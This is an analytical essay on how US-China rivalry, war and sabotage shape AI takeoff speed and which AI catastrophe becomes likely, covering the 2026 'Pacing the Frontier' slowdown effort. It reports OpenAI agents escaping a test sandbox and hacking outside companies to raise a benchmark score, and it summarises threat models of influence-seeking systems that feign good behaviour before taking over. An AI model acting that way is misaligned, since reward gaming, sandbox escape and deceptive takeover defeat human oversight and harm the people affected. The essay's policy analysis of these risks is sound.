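Confirmed attacks on data centres occurred during the war with Iran. In early March 2026, drones directly struck two Amazon Web Services sites in the United Arab Emirates, and a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain, according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune that the outages affected banking and payments. Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had attacked Amazon because it supported the American military.

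In July, the Guards claimed another attack on an Amazon data centre in Bahrain. They called it a response to American strikes on the construction site of the Darkhovin nuclear power plant, according to *IRGC Attacks Amazon Data Center in Bahrain in Response to US Strikes* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik.

Amazon had not fully restored service by mid-September, more than six months after the first strikes. Haranas (2026) reports in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* that the Bahrain region was effectively offline and that Amazon could not recover data held only in one of its three UAE zones. Amazon promised an update "in the coming months" but gave no date for completing repairs.

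The attacks show that cheap weapons can disable a data centre for longer than a short takeoff might last. But most customers moved to other regions by restoring backups or copying data they could still reach. An AI developer with several sites could do the same with its models, although it would lose the use of the damaged chips.

We can learn very little about deterrence from Iran's case. Iran's stated motives concerned the American military and a nuclear plant, not the pace of AI research. It was also already at war, so it had less to lose from escalation than China would have if it attacked an American data centre in peacetime.

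The UAE had planned a 5-gigawatt AI campus, with more than two and a half times the data-centre capacity that OpenAI had at the end of 2025. The war led officials to rethink the project, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026) reports that Iran had named the campus as a target and that the UAE now plans a network of smaller, hardened sites instead. The UAE is also considering putting some of the infrastructure underground, which would test the claim that large data centres are too hot to bury easily.

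The threatened government chose to disperse its project rather than abandon it. The danger may still have slowed the project. Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* reports that OpenAI was due to take a fifth of the capacity but had not signed a lease well over a year after the announcement. However, a lease can stall for many reasons.

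## The 2026 attempt to slow AI development

A government could agree with a rival that both will slow their AI development, instead of sabotaging the rival's project. The usual objection comes from the race model, in which a project that slows down gives the project behind it a reason to overtake. People inside the leading American companies asked for a slowdown anyway in 2026, which provides some evidence of how far the objection holds.

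### From a contingency plan to a speed limit

In June, Anthropic warned that AI models might soon begin building their own successors. It wanted AI companies, itself included, to prepare for a coordinated slowdown that would begin only if this happened (Stokel-Walker, *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement*, 2026). Anthropic also wanted to keep China behind. In a paper on two scenarios for 2028, it argued that democracies must lead in AI and that their main task was to avoid squandering their advantage.

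On 21 July, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. The agents were trying to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The next call to slow AI development came a week later, when more than 1,200 employees of the leading laboratories published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier".

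The statement urged the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development, according to MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026). Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) explains that the employees wanted to be able to slow down if necessary. They didn't ask any company to slow down immediately. Because the effort would be international, it could also lead to limits on Chinese developers.

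The programmer Simon Willison later counted 1,324 signatures, including that of OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026), Mowshowitz quotes an early tally in which 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's had signed. These shares are rough because the staff numbers come from LinkedIn. Prominent researchers signed at a higher rate, and xAI was conspicuously missing.

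On 12 September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown in AI development. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons. The first is that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second is the attack on Hugging Face, which worried Amodei because the agents had acted as a devoted collective and sacrificed themselves for the group. He feared that a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

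Amodei uses "pacing" to mean that companies take enough time to make each model safe and that outside evaluators confirm it. Training would continue. Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators such as METR the kind of access its employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

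Amodei didn't require China to slow down first, and he wrote that the steps need not happen strictly in order. He hoped to gain a year or two for safety research, but he wanted the United States to keep its lead and its export controls on chips.

*Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Altman, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft all agreed with the essay within hours. Nvidia's Jensen Huang disagreed. Agreeing with an essay, however, doesn't oblige a company to delay anything.

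On 30 November, Amodei outlined a law that would require companies at or near the frontier to assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using it internally. The government or licensed testers could block a model's release or even its training. If a model's capabilities had outrun its safeguards, the company could not continue. The most novel part was a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, under which a company would wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one. Amodei recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment.

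In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build it first. He also supports three bills to tighten chip controls. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Amodei answers worries about China by arguing that the United States has other ways to restrain China and is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. American companies would therefore slow down under American law while the government tried to stop China from using the time to catch up.

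### How much a waiting period could slow takeoff

A wait of fixed length matters more as takeoff speeds up. In the earlier example with *r* = 2, takeoff lasts about a year and each doubling of cumulative research takes half as long as the one before. Suppose takeoff consists of ten such doublings, and after each one the developer trains a new model and must wait before using it for further research. That makes nine waits between the first doubling and the last. The table shows how long takeoff would last if research stopped completely during each wait.

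| Wait after each new model | Total delay | Length of takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 12 months |
| 14 days | 4 months | 16 months |
| 60 days | 18 months | 30 months |
| 90 days | 27 months | 39 months |

The real delays would be shorter because people and older models could continue the research. Early in takeoff, 14 days would add little to a step that takes months. The wait would matter most near the end, when new models would otherwise arrive within days or hours of each other.

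The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström thinks Anthropic's 14-day wait is far too short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes that a takeoff might need only six more generations of Claude, in which case the waits would add just 12 weeks. After the September essay, he had compared Amodei to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 km/h to 50. He wants the driver to stop, and he now thinks 85 would have been more accurate than 50.

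Amodei argues that even a short wait keeps a new model from immediately starting work on the next generation. Anthropic may also lengthen the wait over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

The rule leaves some room for evasion. Anthropic can still use the new model for safety and security research during the 14 days, and some of that work, such as finding bugs in training code, could also help it build a better model. The wait also applies only to models that advance the frontier, and someone has to judge which models meet that condition.

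### How Washington and Beijing responded

Trump rejected new limits on AI. After meeting Xi in Washington on 25 September, he said he would leave AI regulation "exactly where it is", with the Justice Department as the main safeguard, as Mills reports in *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (2026). He said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). At a summit in Shenzhen in November, he opposed global AI regulation, while Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

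Parekh recalls that the US government called the September proposal a hoax. But Amodei notes that a later White House document, the Accord on Super Intelligence, advocated industry-wide steps similar to one part of the proposal, the use of embedded evaluators.

The Chinese response was also mixed. The foreign ministry accused those calling for a slowdown of fear-mongering, and some in China suspect that a slowdown is meant to protect the American lead. Amodei's essays give grounds for this suspicion, because he promises to preserve that lead and wants tighter controls on China's chips. But China welcomed talks with the United States as an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026).

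The US and China began talks on AI as part of trade negotiations in September, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). After Trump and Xi met, both governments announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. The White House called the dialogue the Super Intelligence Dialogue, and the Chinese government called it the AI Dialogue. In statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), both governments scheduled another exchange for no later than November.

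It is unclear whether the dialogue held a separate session in November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. But on 24 November, five days after that meeting, a caption to Gilad Abiri's article in Caixin still described the next session as due that month.

Trump and Xi discussed AI themselves in Shenzhen. They agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" and talked about superintelligence without defining it, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Trump said they would work out joint safety measures, according to the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti. Bessent said they had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*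 (2026). That could make AI safer in a crisis, but it wouldn't slow AI research.

The incident channel also needed more work. Just before the summit, public statements still didn't specify who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). A Chinese commentary, Wallstreetcn's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, had said the governments should use the November dialogue to agree first on what counts as a major risk, and also to decide which incidents to report, how quickly, and what to do if one side failed to report. It said Chinese negotiators had left such details for November because time was short in September.

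### What checking a slowdown would require

Each government would need to detect cheating before the cheater gained a large lead. If one country secretly develops AI at twice the permitted pace, six months of undetected work puts it six months ahead. At ten times the permitted pace, which is more plausible during takeoff, three weeks would put it about as far ahead. Inspections that are frequent enough before takeoff could therefore be much too infrequent once it begins.

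The difficulty also depends on what the agreement limits.

| What the agreement limits | What inspectors would need | What could continue |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity for new data centres | Satellite images and power records | Better algorithms, and better chips in old buildings |
| Size of training runs | A count of chips and records of their use | Better algorithms and smaller runs |
| Use of new models in AI research | Access to staff, code and computer logs | Research by people and older models |
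| Capability of new models | Access to the models before release | Progress that the tests miss |

Electricity is probably the easiest to monitor, because large data centres and their power supplies are hard to hide. On the earlier round figures, halting compute growth would cut effective compute growth from 12x a year to 3x. A normal year's progress would then take about 27 months, or somewhat less if companies replaced old chips with more energy-efficient ones.

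A freeze on new power would be hard for China to accept, because it would preserve America's roughly sevenfold lead in compute. The United States would have trouble accepting an equal ceiling, because China could keep building up to it while the United States stood still. The two governments would have to negotiate a ratio between these extremes, and the export controls would be an obvious bargaining chip.

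In a more ambitious proposal from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues call for a coalition led by the United States and China to restrict both the scale of AI training and dangerous AI research. People could keep using current, safe AI. The proposal relies heavily on verification because the parties don't trust each other. The research limits would be the hardest to check, since a researcher can work out a better algorithm on a whiteboard, without the large number of chips a training run needs.

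Amodei's embedded evaluators could check more than satellites can. He compares them to the regulators who sometimes work inside banks, and considers them key to verifying any promise to slow down. METR's work at Anthropic shows that outsiders can do such checks, but everyone else still has to trust METR's account of the results because of Anthropic's redactions.

China would have little reason to trust an American nonprofit's report on Anthropic, and the US government would be just as sceptical of a Chinese report on DeepSeek. Each country would have to admit the other's inspectors or find a third party that both trusted. Either arrangement could expose commercial and military secrets.

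Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* argues that Amodei's coalition is too narrow to address a global risk. It proposes a United Nations process on verification, using arms-control methods that can work between rivals. An international body would then certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them where necessary. This might make the limits more acceptable to China. But negotiating the body could take years, and Amodei expected a dangerous swarm to be possible within 6 to 12 months.

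### Whether any laboratory has slowed

OpenAI briefly stopped at least some of its work. Altman said the Hugging Face security breach had forced the company to pause model training, according to Axios. OpenAI's pretraining loss still fell rapidly during 2026, with no sign of a lasting slowdown.

Anthropic's actions are better evidence of a deliberate slowdown. The company delayed pretraining its next model from November until at least January, mainly to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. Amodei says that no safety or security incident caused the delay, and that Anthropic will extend it if it isn't satisfied by January. The company also delayed full internal use of a frontier model.

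The delay in pretraining lasts at least six weeks. Effective compute grows 12x a year, so six weeks of growth is a factor of about 1.3. The loss may be smaller because Anthropic can use the chips for experiments or later stages of training in the meantime. Even if it loses all six weeks, a year at the doubled pace that METR measured would still bring 92 weeks of progress at the old pace.

Anthropic has also moved researchers away from making models more capable. According to Parekh, dozens of technical staff had already switched to alignment, security and safeguards, and over 100 more were moving. Those 100 are about 2% of the company's workforce by LinkedIn's count, but they come from important teams and include several of its most senior capability researchers, so their move could slow capability research disproportionately.

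Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. The pause mainly slows customers and competitors who want to learn from the models. Anthropic can still use unreleased models for its own research, so the pause could widen the gap between public and private AI without slowing takeoff.

Almost all the evidence about Anthropic's measures comes from Amodei, who has an interest in presenting the company as responsible. The embedded evaluators could check whether Anthropic has kept its chips and staff off capability work. Anthropic has probably slowed a little relative to its own plans, but there is no good evidence that the industry as a whole has.

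### What stood in the way

Rivalry with China doesn't explain why Anthropic chose a 14-day wait instead of the 60 to 90 days that Amodei recommended. According to Parekh, Amodei puts the American lead over China at no more than 6 to 12 months in most cases. A single 90-day wait would fit within that lead. But Amodei writes that American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart", as Lotz quotes in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026), so the same wait could let OpenAI or Google overtake Anthropic. Rivalry with China would matter more if Anthropic repeated the wait for several models, because three 90-day waits could use up nine months.

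The Straits Times also points to pressure from investors. Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq in November and had fallen below their $83 offering price the week before Amodei's second essay. They rose about 8% to $98.85 on the morning he published it. Share prices move for many reasons, but investors did not obviously react badly to the announcement of a delay. They might react differently to a delay of six months.

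A joint slowdown by all the American companies would remove much of the commercial problem. Amodei says some forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support, presumably because antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. Congress could avoid this difficulty by imposing the same wait on every company, but neither Congress nor Trump had done so by early December.

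It's hard to say how much of Trump's opposition comes from rivalry. He says he wants to protect the American lead, but in December 2025 his administration agreed to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China, which would help Chinese companies catch up. Politicians also tried that year to stop states from regulating AI, without passing federal rules to replace state ones. Both moves favored the American technology industry, so dislike of regulation probably explains part of his position.

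The next Congress will help show whether domestic politics or rivalry with China was the larger obstacle in 2026. Lotz notes that the balance of power in Washington is about to shift and that calls for restrictions on AI are growing. If Congress passes a speed limit while relations with China stay much the same, domestic politics was the larger obstacle. If a majority wants the limit but drops it because China hasn't agreed to one, the case for blaming rivalry will be stronger.

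Rivalry did more to obstruct a mutual slowdown. The Commerce Department tightened its chip rules three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. After returning, Bessent said American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the leaders were friendly but that their disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved. The dialogue's known agenda covered incidents and testing but did not include a limit on the speed of AI research.

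Shared fear also seems to have helped get the two governments talking. They started discussing AI about two months after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped. Bessent named out-of-control agents as one of the main risks on which he hoped to reach a consensus, according to Sing Tao Daily's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制* (2026). The warning in *Qiushi* about AI that escapes human constraints suggests that some Chinese officials share this fear.

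But relations were already improving for other reasons. The September discussion took place during trade talks, and the Shenzhen meeting was the third between Trump and Xi that year. Fear of AI probably put escaped agents on the agenda, but the negotiators were meeting partly because of trade.

The events of 2026 count against the strongest claim about rivalry, that a leader can't slow down at all while a rival keeps going. Anthropic delayed a model without any promise from China or its American competitors. A mutual pause remains largely untested because the main American plan ruled one out from the start, and neither government is known to have offered one. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

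## Whether conflict decides which kind of AI catastrophe becomes possible

Besides changing the speed of AI development, rivalry between states could affect which kind of catastrophe people need to prepare for. A government worried about one runaway system would watch the largest AI project closely, while one worried about gradual loss of control would track how much work its ministries, companies and army were handing to AI. If conflict decides which danger arises, governments could use the state of relations between Washington and Beijing to judge which one to expect.

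### The seven cases compared

In the table below, "measured" means someone observed the effect, "calculated" means it follows from real figures and some assumptions, and "imagined" means the numbers are illustrative or fictional.

| Case | Input changed | Direction | Kind of effect | How long it lasts | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race model | Time for safety work | Faster | Level (removes a one-time delay) | Nine months in the worked example | Imagined |
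| Crash programme | Compute of the largest project | Faster | Level | Worth 6 to 8 months before takeoff; could cut takeoff to about a quarter | Calculated |
| *AI 2027* | Time for safety work, and compute of the largest project | Faster if the committee races, slower if it doesn't | Level | Four months between the two endings | Imagined |
| Chip controls | China's supply of new chips | Slower in China, slightly faster in the US | Mostly growth rate | Until China makes enough memory, perhaps in the 2030s | Gaps measured; the controls' share of them calculated |
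| War over Taiwan | The world's supply of new chips | Slower worldwide, perhaps faster for one pooled project | Stop | Months after a blockade, years after an invasion | Calculated |
| Sabotage | The leading project's chips | Slower if it works, faster if fear of it makes projects hurry | Level | Until the project replaces the chips | Calculated; damage from Iran's strikes measured |
| The 2026 slowdown | Waiting time before training or using a model | Slower | Short stops | At least six weeks for one model, 14 days for later ones | Anthropic's own account; effect on speed calculated |

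Nobody has measured an effect of rivalry on takeoff speed, because takeoff in the strict sense hasn't begun. The existing measurements cover the gap between American and Chinese AI and the damage to some data centres in the Gulf. Most of the effects are one-time shifts of months, which would matter much more if takeoff lasts one year than if it lasts ten.

Five of the seven cases also change who holds the chips. A crash programme merges companies, as does the president in *AI 2027*. Export controls keep chips out of China, a war could prompt a government to seize them, and sabotage destroys the leader's chips. These changes may affect the kind of catastrophe more than the months gained or lost.

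### The selection argument

The claim that conflict decides the kind of catastrophe has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Conflict between states changes the speed of takeoff and the concentration of compute.
2. Speed and concentration determine which threat models are feasible.
3. So conflict between states selects the threat model.

The conclusion doesn't quite follow without a further premise, that conflict changes speed or concentration enough to open one route to catastrophe or close another. Similarly, temperature determines whether a lake freezes, and a small heater raises the temperature, but not enough to stop the lake from freezing.

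"Selects" is also ambiguous. It could mean that conflict leaves only one route open, or that it makes one route more likely than it would otherwise be. The weaker meaning is much easier to defend and would still help a government decide what to prepare for.

### What each route requires

A fast takeover requires a short takeoff and one dominant system, but not widespread adoption of AI, because the system seizes power that nobody gave it.

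Other routes depend on people handing over power first. In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI researcher Paul Christiano describes a catastrophe that starts with AI becoming very good at achieving measurable goals. A police force can lower reported crime by preventing crime or by suppressing complaints, and a system that learns by trial and error may learn to suppress complaints if that works better. As companies, police forces and legislatures come to rely on such systems, people slowly lose the ability to steer society. People may never all agree that things have gone wrong, partly because they really will be getting richer for a while.

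Christiano adds a more violent possibility, in which training produces some systems that seek influence. These systems would be hard to spot because behaving well is the best way to gain influence. They would keep behaving well until society depended on AI so heavily that it could not recover if many systems failed together. Christiano expects that failure to come during a period of vulnerability, such as a conflict between states or a serious cyberattack. A war could therefore trigger a catastrophe without changing the speed of takeoff.

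Both of Christiano's stories assume that people have already deployed AI broadly, which he thinks becomes less likely as takeoff gets faster. If takeoff is fast enough, he expects something closer to the popular image of one powerful system that surprises its creators.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Position* (2025) and a longer paper, *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), that gradual loss of control doesn't require a takeoff in AI capability. Economies and governments serve people partly because they need people to work, pay taxes and fight. As AI replaces people in these roles, people lose that leverage, even if each system does what its owner wants. The process requires wide adoption of AI and enough time for institutions to change.

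Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) is harder to fit into the selection argument. Critch describes processes that continue no matter who carries out the steps, just as a group walking to a restaurant keeps going when one person wanders off. His main example is competition to produce more. In it, companies automate their management to keep up with competitors, then trade mostly with other automated companies. People can't shut the companies down because everyone depends on them, and the companies eventually use up the farmland, water and oxygen that people need.

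In one version of Critch's story this takes years. In another, automated organisations have deals with almost every major company by day 150 and start covering the Earth with factories in the second year. Critch says such processes can arise at any speed and depend on how the participants interact. If he is right, a fast takeoff doesn't rule out a catastrophe caused by many competing systems, and the number of projects of similar strength would be a better guide to the kind of catastrophe than the speed of takeoff.

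### Three proposed pairings

One natural version of the selection argument pairs each kind of conflict with one route to catastrophe. A crash programme would lead to a fast takeover by one system, prolonged rivalry between many projects to gradual loss of control, and a blockade followed by a recovery to a sudden jump out of an overhang.

A crash programme could plausibly lead to a fast takeover, since merging American AI projects would concentrate compute and could shorten takeoff. But the merged project could also pause for longer, as in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*. A merger therefore makes a fast takeover easier to carry out or easier to prevent, depending on who runs the project. More predictably, it would end the competition between American systems of similar strength.

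Prolonged rivalry could contribute to gradual loss of control for a different reason. Companies have commercial reasons to automate even without it, but fear of a rival can stop a government from restraining them. In Christiano's story, states that slow down soon fall behind economically and militarily. In one of Critch's stories, countries with strict rules either loosen them or lose significance. *Gradual Disempowerment* lists both geopolitical competition and market pressure as reasons for states to hand functions to AI.

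The philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios treat people as onlookers. People have organised against new technologies before. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023, partly over AI. He also expects AI to spread at different speeds in the United States, the European Union and China, because their institutions differ. So people might keep control in some places after losing it in others.

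Rivalry weakens this protection, since a government that gives in to protesters may fall behind one that doesn't. But rivalry doesn't remove the protection, because a government that has seen a rival lose control of its ministries to AI has a good reason not to copy that rival.

Of these pairings, the link between a blockade and a jump out of an overhang is the weakest. Any faster growth after the war would start from a much lower level, and developers would see it coming as the factories opened. A badly designed cooperation agreement that stopped training runs but not chip factories would be more likely to create a large overhang.

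A war over Taiwan fits Christiano's mass failure better. If armies, power grids and banks already depend on AI when the fighting starts, cyberattacks and broken supply chains would put many AI systems in situations their training didn't cover. The danger would be greater if the war came later, because more people would have adopted AI.

### If the feedback loop outweighs politics

A critic of the selection argument could say that the strength of the feedback loop determines how fast takeoff goes, and that governments change the speed only slightly. If the loop is as strong as Kokotajlo and Lifland forecast, the four months between the two endings of *AI 2027* look trivial by comparison.

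The loop's strength depends on *r*, the number of times software doubles when cumulative research doubles. The table compares the effect of *r* with that of pooling chips. It assumes that AI does all the research, that the stock of chips is fixed, and that the first doubling of cumulative research takes six months. Takeoff ends when software is about 1,000 times better.

| *r* | Length of takeoff | Length with four times the chips from the start |
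|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 months | 3 months |
| 1.5 | 18 months | 5 months |
| 1.25 | 28 months | 7 months |
| 1 | 5 years | 15 months |
| 0.5 | More than 1,000 years | About 300 years |

If *r* is one half, the critic is right, because no government can seize enough chips to produce a takeoff from software alone, although new chips could still speed up progress. If *r* is between 1 and 2, politics matters about as much as technology. Going from *r* = 1 to *r* = 2 makes takeoff five times shorter, and quadrupling the chips makes it four times shorter. A project with *r* = 1 and pooled chips would finish sooner than one with *r* = 1.5 and no pooling.

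These figures leave out serial time, which a merger can't shorten, so they probably overstate the effect of pooling on the fastest takeoffs. They also show only what a government could do if it acted at the right moment. But a short delay can matter if it comes at the right point. In *AI 2027*, four months covers only a small part of the story's research but is long enough to replace the model that would have taken over.

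### Competition without rival states

Commercial competition could make AI advance about as fast even if China and the United States were close allies. Private spending on AI already exceeds what an Apollo-sized programme would add, and AI progress has stayed fairly close to the schedule in *AI 2027* without a Chinese national project. In Critch's stories of automated companies, competition for customers is enough to cause human extinction.

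This objection is largely right about the pace of AI before takeoff. But companies can't ban exports to a whole country, blockade an island or take over their competitors' data centres by law, and those actions change the supply and concentration of chips the most. A company could come to dominate through ordinary growth, but that would take longer than a government-ordered merger, and a government could break the company up.

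Rivalry between states can also make it harder for governments to restrict competition between companies. Without the rivalry with China, opponents of a law that slowed all American AI companies would lose one of their main arguments, though the events of 2026 don't show how much opposition would remain.

### When the expected takeoff causes the conflict

The expectation of a fast takeoff may itself cause the conflict that the selection argument starts with. Rendall and colleagues argue that the mere possibility of taking over the world by reaching superintelligence first could set off an intense arms race. They also think such a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war.

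Jedlička argues that the belief that superintelligence is approaching could cause a sudden break in society before superintelligence arrives, or even if it never does. He calls this a "social singularity" and compares it to a bank run, in which a sound bank fails because enough customers believe it will and withdraw their money. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) likewise warns that tensions may escalate even if superintelligence is far off, because some governments will treat AI as a winner-take-all contest.

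This wouldn't make conflict irrelevant, since fear of a fast takeoff could lead a government to merge its laboratories, and the merger could then shorten takeoff. But the influence of conflict would be hard to measure. If rapid technical progress both frightened governments into crash programmes and led to a fast takeoff, crash programmes and fast takeoffs would occur together even if the programmes did nothing to speed up takeoff.

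A conflict that AI didn't cause would be better evidence. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* considers a war over Taiwanese politics. If AI progress slowed after such a war began, it would be clear that the war had caused the slowdown. The chip controls are weaker evidence, because American officials were already worried about what China's military could do with AI. Public excitement about chatbots didn't cause the controls, which began in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

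Expecting a dangerous takeoff can also reduce rivalry. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a state does best to pause once it considers catastrophe bad enough. So leaders have a reason to race if they expect superintelligence to bring dominance, but a reason to stop if they expect to lose control of it.

### Several dangers from one conflict

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list several catastrophic risks that they consider independent. A misaligned system could take over, people could misuse a system that obeys them, smaller harms could accumulate, or aligned systems could gradually gain control. A single AI race could increase all of these risks, in which case it would not determine which kind of catastrophe becomes possible.

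A race might also cause a war that is itself a catastrophe. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) treats geopolitical risk as a separate category from sudden and gradual loss of control. Critch gives an example in which two countries set their weapons to retaliate automatically and a faulty sensor starts a war that kills everyone. Neither country needs superintelligence for this to happen. Rendall and colleagues point out that the Soviet "dead hand" system was a precedent for automating nuclear launch decisions, and that such automation might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground.

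Conflict can change the relative likelihood of several AI catastrophes without ruling any of them out. In the illustration below, a crash programme raises the chance of a fast takeover from 5% to 20%. If there is no fast takeover, the chance of gradual loss of control is 20%, or 30% if the rivalry behind the programme also leads people to hand more decisions to AI.

| | Fast takeover | Gradual loss of control | Either |
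|---|---|---|---|
| No crash programme | 5% | 19% | 24% |
| Crash programme, same reliance on AI | 20% | 16% | 36% |
| Crash programme, more reliance on AI | 20% | 24% | 44% |

In the middle row, gradual loss of control becomes less likely only because a fast takeover sometimes happens first. In the bottom row, both dangers grow, and fast takeover's share of the total rises from about a fifth to almost half. In that case, a government would be right to pay more attention to fast takeover while continuing to worry about gradual loss of control.

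Some dangers become less likely as others become more likely. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that evidence against a takeover by misaligned AI may also be evidence that misuse is more likely, since people can misuse only a system that does what they ask.

### Two histories with the same chips

Suppose AI takes over all AI research in January 2028. The leading American company has 12% of the world's compute, and its nearest American competitor has the same number of chips and is one month behind. China has pooled its chips into one project, which has 10% of the world's compute and is three months behind the leader. All the projects use equally good methods, with *r* = 1, and nobody adds chips or steals models.

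In one scenario, a crisis over Taiwan leads the US government to merge the five leading laboratories at once, giving the new project 42% of the world's compute. In the other, the crisis passes and the laboratories stay separate.

| | Merger | No merger |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the leader's takeoff | 17 months | 5 years |
| Leader's software compared with its nearest American competitor's at the end | No competitor left | 1.12 times as good |
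| Leader's software compared with China's at the end | About 260 times as good | About 4 times as good |
| Time before China finishes its own takeoff | 58 months | 15 months |

After the merger, a misaligned system would face no opponent of similar strength. It would also have become superhuman in less than a year and a half, before most of the economy had time to reorganise around AI, so the main danger is a fast takeover. The merger also gives the project's leaders an unusually good chance to avoid one. In the race model at maximal enmity, they could spend 58 months on safety without giving China a reason to overtake them, though theft of the AI model could eliminate much of that time.

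Without the merger, no American system is strong enough to defeat the others alone, though several could still cooperate against people. Gradual loss of control is the larger danger, because companies, ministries and armies have five years to hand over decisions to AI, and each has competitors that are doing the same. The leading company can pause for only a month before its American competitor has a reason to overtake it, or for 15 months if the government makes all American companies pause together.

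It is unclear which history is safer. *The polarity problem* supposes that each new AGI has a 10% chance of being aligned. After the merger, the world depends on one system, so the chance of a good result is 10%. If the five American laboratories and the Chinese project each build one, and their chances are independent, there is a 47% chance that at least one is aligned but only a one-in-a-million chance that all six are. More projects are therefore better if one aligned system can protect people from the rest, and much worse if one misaligned system can cause a catastrophe. Projects that use similar methods would tend to fail together, which would make the risks in the two histories more similar.

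The contrast depends on *r*. If *r* is 2, the company that stays separate finishes its takeoff in a year, and its one-month lead leaves it with software 13 times as good as its American competitor's. A fast takeover might be possible with or without the merger. If *r* is one half, software doesn't drive a takeoff in either history, and gradual loss of control is the more likely danger in both. Conflict most affects the kind of catastrophe when *r* is close to 1, because the loop is then strong enough to produce a takeoff but too weak to turn a one-month lead into dominance.
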